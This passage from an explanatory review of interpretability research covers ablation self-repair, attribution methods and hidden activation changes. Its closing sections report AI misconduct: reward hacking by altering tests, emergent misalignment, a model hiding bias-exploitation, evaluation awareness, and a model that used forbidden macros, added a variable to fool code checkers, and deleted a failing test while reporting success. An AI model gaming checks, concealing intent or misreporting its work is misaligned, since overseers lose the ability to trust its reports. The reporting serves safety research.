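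Mueller cautioned in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not true overdetermination, because several active causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect. Two tokens that carry the same information and share a head's attention come close to true overdetermination, at least for attention scores.

### Softening the softmax

Edin and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the backward pass. They divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. Scores of 5, 5 and 0 become 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the third token's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. Because this token has a different value from the other two, the formula for the first score's gradient now gives 0.019 instead of 0.0017. (The exact derivative also divides by the temperature, which would halve the new figure.)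 The result approximates the effect of changing several scores together, rather than the effect of a small change to one.

The full method, GIM, makes two more changes. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, which removes the type of repair that Rushing and Nanda found. It also divides gradients by 2 where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If X = 3 and the network computes 4X × 5X = 180, multiplying X by the gradient gives 360, twice the effect of setting X to zero.

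On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the selected circuits perform the task. The next best method with results for every model and task, a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, averaged 1.56. On a second measure, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the full model's, the two methods scored about the same.

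The comparison with exact patching of one connection at a time is more informative, although it covers only three cases. GIM scored higher than exact patching on two tasks with Qwen-2.5 (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85) and slightly lower on the Mary-and-John task with GPT-2 (2.24 against 2.30). An approximation can evidently find better circuits than an exact measurement that tests each connection alone.

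It is less clear how much of this comes from the temperature. In a related test that scores input tokens, Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn. Removing the temperature usually did less harm than removing either of the others, and sometimes improved the results. They also acknowledge that GIM always assumes the interacting scores will change together, which may be false for a particular intervention.

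### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that other components start compensating after an ablation. They argue that these components respond to the ablated one at a fixed rate, whether or not anything is ablated. A component that normally counteracts a signal does so less when that signal is removed, and this looks like repair.

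A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that responds in proportion to the change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by controlled amounts. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

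Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the paired statement. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m)/(a − m).

A dose of +1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value from the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron, or a similar direction in the weights, contributed to the correct verdict. They found that this contribution E roughly follows a straight line:

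E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the rate of response. They call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

For example, the fitted line for one late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B on true statements is −1.78 − 1.16λ. Its contribution is −2.94 in the normal run, −1.78 at the midpoint and −0.62 when the core is fully reversed. An ablation that moved the core to its midpoint would raise the contribution by 1.16, which looks like help. But the neuron opposes the correct verdict at all three doses, though less strongly as the core moves towards full reversal.

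The core could influence 81 directions, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model.

The test shows that the response is smooth and nearly straight, but not that a straight line describes it best. The new doses lie between the old ones, and a quadratic curve predicted the responses to them better, with about a sixth of the squared error in standardised units. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the line no longer fits, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, the range between the two natural activations. They also chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood,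 so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other directions.

In GPT-2 Small, they applied doses to two name movers and looked at ten later heads from the known circuit. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that they list as backups. The strongest was one of the two heads that push against the correct name, with a slope seven times as large as the next.

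### Is there one mechanism or several?

The law may explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because the dose of an ordinary ablation depends on the prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well outside the range where the law holds. If the activations are 3 and −3, the same ablation is a dose of 0. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for replacing GPT-2's name movers with their averages, 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range for one head and 8% for the other.

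That could explain much of the variation, but they did not test this explanation on the ordinary text where Rushing and Nanda observed the variation. Their evidence comes from two tasks in which the model chooses between two answers.

The two papers also report different figures for normalisation, but the percentages have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda credit it with offsetting about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the increase in the later components they checked. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the core's value with one from the opposite statement, or pushed it further in that direction, which need not shorten the residual stream. They note in an appendix that deletion tends to shorten it, and that their result does not carry over to deletion.

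When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small while holding the normalisation factors fixed, the effects of the known backups still grew about 80% as much as they did when the factors could change. Normalisation therefore contributes to the repair in that circuit, but most of the repair comes from elsewhere.

The phrase "already opposing" is also stronger than the law implies. If own is +0.5 and γ is −0.5, a component contributes nothing in the normal run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 when the core is reversed. This component is a counterweight by definition, but it behaves like a dormant backup that gradually becomes active. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small together directly add 0.57 to the correct answer in the normal run, so as a group their direct contribution does not oppose it.

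The evidence for a steady, graded response is good within the tested range. It fits the weakening of erasure that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda saw, and it makes a sudden switch unlikely in the components tested. The evidence that this response is the only mechanism is weaker. Normalisation rescales every component at once, and softmax moves attention between tokens inside a single head. Both can hide the effect of an ablation without any later component compensating for it.

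### Removing components together

Joint ablation can expose a backup directly. Gong and colleagues take a set of components already known to be important and ablate every other component twice, once with the known set in place and once with it removed. A component's score is how much its effect grows when the known set is removed. In the network y = h + b + n, where h is the known set, removing b does nothing while h is present but lowers the output by 1 once h is gone, so b scores above zero. Removing n does nothing in either case, so n scores zero.

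They tested whether this could find the eight backup heads among the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small that are not name movers. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a random backup head above a random non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 0.60 |
| GradDrop, the best attribution score from the normal run | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect measured only after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
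| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |

A gradient-based estimate of the growth did almost as well, at 0.938, so comparing two states of the model mattered more than measuring each effect exactly. The choice of heads also mattered, because the probability fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

Removing the name movers in stages supports the same conclusion. The backups' response increased with each step, while the response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

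The method is less proven outside this circuit. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Some circuits may also have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of this kind in four models, after removing the circuit that handled whether a noun refers to something alive. The search found almost nothing that could replace the circuit, but it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

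### Too many combinations to test

Computing a growth score requires knowing which set of components to remove, and ablating components one at a time may not reveal that set. The alternative is to try combinations. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of any size. Its 36,864 feed-forward neurons form 679 million pairs. Mueller considers searching every combination impractical, even with fast approximations such as attribution patching.

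A component with a large direct effect and a small total effect is a good candidate for joint ablation, so comparing the two effects narrows the search. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by their large direct effects, before they knew about the backups. The comparison doesn't help with components that act only through later layers, because they have no direct effect.

Mueller recommends adding signals as well as removing them, which can reveal both components of an OR gate. He also suggests greedy search, which builds a group by adding whichever component makes the most difference at each step. It can still miss a pair if neither member has any effect alone, since nothing then favours choosing either first.

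Wang and colleagues used greedy search to check whether their circuit was complete. If it was, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have had similar results. The results were similar when they removed random groups of heads, or all the heads of one type. But the greedy search found groups whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original score. Most of these groups mixed heads of several types, and the researchers could not explain why those heads belonged together.

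## Does an internal change matter if the output stays the same?

A score of zero is misleading for an ablated part that has a backup, because that part was helping to produce the output, but it is correct for a unit whose output nothing else uses. Attribution methods are meant to identify what produced a particular output, so whether a zero is a fault depends on whether the reader wants to know that.

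### Why attributions should ignore the implementation

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal on every input, even if the networks are built differently. They propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires such networks to receive identical attributions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues from the definition of an attribution, which assigns credit for the output to the input features and doesn't refer to how the network computes that output. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs, so that several settings of the weights give the same function. The random starting weights can affect which setting training reaches, and the paper considers it undesirable for an explanation to vary for that reason.

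Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule, ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂g, which gives the same result whether or not the calculation passes through an internal quantity h. Methods that integrate gradients satisfy it for the same reason. DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes instead, and combining these step by step can give different scores for different implementations. Take two networks whose inputs are never negative:

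f = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂).

If x₁ is above 1, the inner ReLU in g leaves its input unchanged. If x₁ is 1 or less, both networks output zero. The networks therefore give the same output for every input, and that output rises from 0 to 1 when the input goes from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
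| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

The axiom implies that any input attribution with this property is the same for two functionally equivalent networks, however much their hidden activations differ. Someone who only uses the outputs loses nothing, since the two networks behave identically.

For a language model, "every input" has to include embedding vectors that don't correspond to any token, because integrated gradients follows a path through such vectors. Two models could give the same outputs on all real text but differ at those points, and then their attributions could differ too.

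The axiom also applies only to input scores, so scores for hidden units can differ between functionally equivalent networks. The toy network has hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, so it computes y = x. A network with activations (0, x/2, 0) and the same output weights computes the same function. With a baseline of zero, conductance attributes the output entirely to h₃ in the first network and to h₂ in the second. But h₁ scores zero in both, as the dummy axiom requires, even though it equals x in the first and is always 0 in the second.

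### Agreement on the tested inputs only

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Researchers can't test them all, so in practice they know only that two models agree on the inputs they tested. That agreement can guarantee little, as a small example shows.

Let x be a number from 0 to 1, and let t be 1 if the input contains some unusual trigger and 0 otherwise. Network A outputs x. Network B has one extra hidden unit:

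B = x − 10 × ReLU(x + t − 1).

| x | t | Output of A | Extra unit in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −7.2 |

If every test input has t = 0, the extra term is always zero. A and B then give the same outputs, and for x below 1 they also have the same gradients, 1 with respect to x and 0 with respect to t. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives A and B the same scores. Ablating the extra unit or patching in its value from another test input has no effect.

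Makelov and colleagues define two terms that distinguish the extra unit in B from a unit that the rest of the network doesn't use. A part of the activations is causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. It is dormant if swapping in its values from other inputs almost never changes the output much, but setting it to some other value would. The unit h₁ in the toy network is disconnected. The extra unit in B is dormant on inputs without the trigger, but stops being dormant once the test set includes enough inputs with the trigger.

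Some clues to the extra unit are available even without the trigger. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is −10 on every test input, but it would also be −10 if the unit ignored t and computed ReLU(x − 1), which is zero on every possible input. A different baseline can reveal more. From a baseline of (1, 1) to the input (0.8, 0), integrated gradients gives x and t scores of −0.2 and 0 in network A, and about 1.5 and 8.3 in network B. But choosing that baseline requires already suspecting t.

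In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered the first-layer weights only in directions absent from the training images, such as a pixel that is black in all of them. This left the outputs on the training images unchanged and didn't raise the error on test images. But when the researchers added random noise to the images, the altered networks made more mistakes than the originals. They also altered networks in three ways that preserve the output on every possible input, and the noise did no extra harm to those networks.

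### Different internals behind the same output

The same work shows how freely hidden activations can vary. For networks with two layers and no nonlinear step, Braun and colleagues derive every setting of the weights that solves a given task as well as possible. Almost any pattern of hidden activations is compatible with some solution. They also adjusted a digit-recognising network until its hidden activations on 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. (This constraint is weaker than keeping all the output probabilities.)

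A probe can fail even when the network's behaviour has not changed. When Braun and colleagues moved a linear network at random among equally good solutions, a linear decoder trained on its initial hidden activations soon became inaccurate.

The elephants show what is possible, not what training usually produces. Braun and colleagues also find a reason why trained networks might be less arbitrary. If random noise disturbs the weights of a linear network, its expected error is, with suitably scaled noise, a constant plus a term proportional to

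‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where H contains the hidden activations on the training data and W₂ the output weights. The solutions that best tolerate this noise keep both small. In these solutions, the task fully determines how similar the hidden activations are for any two inputs.

Even disconnected units have some importance when a network's weights are noisy. The researchers altered networks without changing their output by adding hidden neurons with outgoing weights of zero, duplicating neurons, or scaling up neurons' incoming weights and scaling down their outgoing ones. When they then added noise to the weights, all three kinds of altered network lost accuracy faster than the originals. Noise can reconnect a disconnected unit. In the toy network, if the output weight on h₁ drifts from 0 to 0.01, the output shifts by 0.01 when h₁ is 1, but by 10 when h₁ is 1,000.

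*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that nobody designed to differ internally. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so a single picture shows the network's behaviour on all its inputs. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

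In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output. When the researchers changed one weight at a time, changing some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast when they looked at the hidden layers in other coordinates and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

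Kumar and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network's internals don't matter if its picture is right. They argue that learning works by changing weights, so a network that breaks down under small weight changes should be harder to build on. The results of changing the weights support this for the skull and two other pictures. That large language models have the same defect is still a hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention.

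### Several explanations of one network

A single network with fixed weights can also have more than one explanation that matches its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links inputs to output.

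They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation either. Of the two XOR algorithms tested, both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even when the researchers swapped activations between inputs.

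As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The network does one computation, and many descriptions of it pass the tests, so these counts don't mean that it computes XOR in 45,500 ways. The criterion for a circuit is also lenient. A circuit only has to give the right answers by itself, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. They also acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who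 expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

### Large changes that do nothing

A large internal change isn't necessarily important. A change inside a feed-forward block has no effect downstream, however large it is, if it is confined to dimensions that the block's output matrix maps to zero.

The size of a change can also be misleading when later layers do use the activation. Grant and colleagues describe an idealised case in which a later layer responds only to the sign of a quantity. Moving the quantity from 1 to 1,000 has no effect on the output, but moving it from 0.1 to −0.1 does. The positive values form one stable region and the negative values another, and the activation can move within either region without changing the output. The effect of a change here depends on how far the activation is from the edge of its region rather than on the size of the change.

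In trained language models, most of the change in the final vector between two inputs can be irrelevant to a given score. *Whose Effect Is It?* examined thirteen models on tasks with two possible answers. It measured the angle between the average change in the final vector across paired inputs and the direction that determines the logit difference between the answers. At 90°, the change would have no effect on that difference. The median angle was 79.7°, which means the part of the change that affects the score is only about 18% as long as the whole change. The rest may still affect the logits of other tokens.

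The paper also cites a case from Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Decoded but unused* (2026). A probe could read moral framing from a pretrained model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. According to that work's subtitle, instruction tuning then "routes moral framing into the judgment readout". So information that has no measurable effect on a model's output may begin to affect it after further training.

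### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

A direction that seems idle may still have a use. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which sit in a model's last feed-forward block and have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Training normally penalises large weights, so the researchers suspected these neurons had some other use.

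In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix nearly erases about a dozen of the final vector's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, but their writing also makes the vector longer, so the normalisation step before the unembedding shrinks the vector's components in the other dimensions.

For example, suppose the part of the vector that the unembedding reads has length 3, and the gap between the top two logits is 15 divided by the vector's total length. With nothing in the erased dimensions, the total length is 3 and the gap is 5. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 in those dimensions, the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the gap falls to 3. With only two tokens, the top token stays the same, but its probability drops from 99.3% to 95.3%.

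Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the normalisation factor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the factor did not significantly change the effect on the model's prediction error. For the six entropy neurons they selected, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. On repeated text, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the prediction error if it doesn't.

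A score that records only the top token will usually miss these neurons. A method that treats the normalisation factor as a constant will also give them almost no credit, even if it uses probabilities. The GIM method of Edin and colleagues does this in its backward pass to help detect components that self-repair would otherwise hide, but this can also cause it to miss these neurons.

### Effects that the intervention creates

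An intervention can also make an idle direction look important. In the toy network, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose an input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run where an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output unchanged. But patching along the direction halfway between them moves both by the same amount and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

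The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined how far the patch moved the activations, and part of that movement went into h₂, which is always 0 in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the network uses h₃ to carry the input to the output, even though the patched direction appears to do so.

The patch in GPT-2 Small that cut the logit difference by 46.7% follows the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues found its direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference for this direction, which lies in a feed-forward block, and for another in the residual stream. In the residual stream, they counted as unread whatever the name mover heads don't read.

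| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the unread part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward block but little of it in the residual stream, so only the feed-forward direction behaves like the illusion. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

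Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a direction can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model, and may be evidence of latent causal structure. The dispute is partly about what the patch should test. The patch shows that the model can respond to an altered state, but not that it enters that state on its own.

*Whose Effect Is It?* measures this distinction by comparing the effect of patching along a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. Suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between two inputs and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state doesn't change the output. Patching only along the diagonal (1, 1) moves the state by (½, ½) and changes the output by ½. The whole-state patch also includes the perpendicular part, (½, −½), which changes the output by −½ and cancels this effect.

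Across six small models, patching a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 of these places, the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. When *Whose Effect Is It?* trained the directions to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising the change, most of the excess effect disappeared. Whole-state patching is a good check on what the network does with the inputs tested, but it would show zero effect for the dormant unit in network B on every input without the trigger.

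### How to test whether a change matters

An internal change that doesn't affect the output score still matters if it would change the output on other inputs, at later steps or after a further intervention. The table shows how this test applies to the examples so far and to one new case that involves later tokens.

| Internal change | What stays the same | What would show that it matters |
|---|---|---|
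| New coordinates that the next layer undoes | Every output | Editing the activations, or reading them with an old probe |
| A larger activation in an unread unit | Every output | Changing the weights that read the unit |
| A dormant term | Outputs on the tested inputs | An input that contains the trigger |
| A new backup unit | Outputs while the main unit works | Ablating the main unit |
| Information stored for a later token | The next token's probabilities | The probabilities of later tokens |
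| A more active entropy neuron | The top token | A score that reflects confidence |

Testing the network on other inputs is the most direct check, because it shows what the unaltered network does. But the right inputs are hard to choose. Thousands of prompts like the original ones would not expose network B unless at least one contained the trigger.

An internal change can matter even when the next token's score stays the same, because attention heads at later positions can use what the model computed earlier. Most output scores cover only the next token, so if a middle layer writes something at the tenth token that affects only the fiftieth, a score for the eleventh won't reflect it. A change to the last layer's output at one position can influence later text only through the token that the model picks, because that output feeds only the logits at that position.

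Further interventions can reveal backups and differences such as those between the two skull networks, but they need the most care because a researcher with enough freedom to choose the intervention can make an effect appear almost anywhere, as the experiments with learned directions show. An effect is stronger evidence about the network's own computation if the patched values come from real inputs and the effect holds up after the unread part is removed and when compared with the whole state. An effect that appears only under an artificial edit shows that a route to the output exists. *Whose Effect Is It?* does not settle whether any input can open such a route without an edit.

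## Have such changes been found in language models?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report language models whose activations showed something their visible behaviour did not. Few of these cases closely fit the definition of an output-preserving change, mainly because most of the studies assessed the text a model wrote instead of measuring its output probabilities.

### A latent that rose while the test score stayed at zero

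In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes inside the model when this happens.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 test prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. This ranking doesn't score outputs, so it can include latents that have no effect on the answers. To filter those out, they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. They kept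 the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten latents responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it made them less misaligned.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers:

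| Training data | Bad share at which the latent was clearly more active | Bad share at which mild misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

With 5% bad data, the misalignment score was 0% for both kinds of training data. That score alone would have suggested that the bad data had done no harm.

The same mismatch appeared after fine-tuning on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The training examples were programs that passed their tests by altering the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected answers. The fine-tuned model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Its behaviour did change on other tests, where it more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, removed safety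 checks while optimising for something else, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

A third mismatch came from repairing a misaligned model. The model had been trained on insecure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.5% after only 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health advice. The latent also became less active, but it did not return to its original level.

Conversely, some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned responses even though the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. This happened mostly when the models were also partly incoherent. The latent therefore indicates one kind of misalignment, and low activity does not rule out others.

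### What a score of 0% leaves open

The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a grading model rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice, so ratings could rise from 1 to 3 without changing the score. The score is also estimated from a sample, so if none of 1,000 sampled answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoids relying on samples alone. Besides grading sampled answers, it measures how strongly a model favours a fixed misaligned answer yᵐ over a fixed aligned answer yᵃ to the same prompt x:

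S = q(yᵐ | x) − q(yᵃ | x),

where q is the average log-probability per token. Fine-tuning can raise S even if the model never produces the misaligned answer.

For example, suppose a misaligned answer is 50 tokens long and fine-tuning raises its average log-probability from −2.0 to −1.8 per token. The log-probability of the whole answer rises from −100 to −90, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely. But its probability is only about 10⁻³⁹, so it would not appear in any realistic number of samples.

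Two results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the 5% models' probabilities had also changed. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona latent made the bad answers in the training sets more probable and most of the correct answers less probable, so the latent affects token probabilities, unlike a unit that no later computation uses. In a wider set of tests, the rate of vulnerable code was also the first measure to rise above its baseline as the share of bad code grew, so narrow misbehaviour may begin slightly before broad misbehaviour.

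Counting malicious answers did not reveal the change, but an attribution method applied to the probability of a bad answer might well have identified this latent as a contributor.

### Turning activations into text and back

The persona study started from a known misbehaviour and a set of prompts that triggered it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs neither. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into a written description and then tries to recover the vector from the description. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

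1. The verbaliser takes an activation vector h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor takes only that description and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.

Both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it recovers every vector exactly. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variance.

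This objective does not include the output of the model under study. Training rewards descriptions of whatever accounts for much of the variation in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. In principle, an NLA can therefore describe an internal change that would score zero in every output-based explanation.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The rhyme comes several words after the line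 break, so a score for the next token, "His", might capture little of this plan.

### Signs of test awareness that the text does not mention

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated this suspicion but its text did not.

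For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and a grading model checked them for references to being tested. One such reference was enough to flag the transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives some of the rates:

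| Transcripts | Flagged by the NLA |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real claude.ai use, from users who allowed training on their data | Under 1% |

The counting rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate in real use suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, although ordinary conversations also look less like tests. The method can also miss cases. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model itself did by writing that it suspected a test, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens usually missed the short passage where it wrote this.

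Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers varied conditions that should make this more or less likely:

- **Real use.** The NLA flagged evaluation transcripts more often than transcripts from real use.
- **Steering.** Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
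- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same, although several of the differences were within noise.

These results are good evidence that the rate tracks something related to testing. But the researchers warn that the rate isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

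Another test applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The result depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

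The verbaliser's individual descriptions are often wrong. They quote phrases that aren't in the prompt, and training did not reduce this problem. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. Claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its prompt. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain, and some information in the activations may be impossible to put into words.

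Even if the readings are accurate, they don't show that awareness of a test left the output unchanged. The text does not mention a test, but there is no response from the same model without the awareness to compare it with, and other evidence suggests that such a response might differ. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety testing, describes steering an early version away from directions linked to test awareness. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. The awareness was therefore affecting that model's output, even when the text did not mention it.

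### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The system card also covers cases of misconduct. In one training task, the model used macros, which are small programs that automate steps, even though the instructions forbade them. It also added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The model's text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser described this line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

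In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model's text never mentioned grading. The SAE had no active latent for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributes to the SAE's limits. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about graders affected the model's output in either case.

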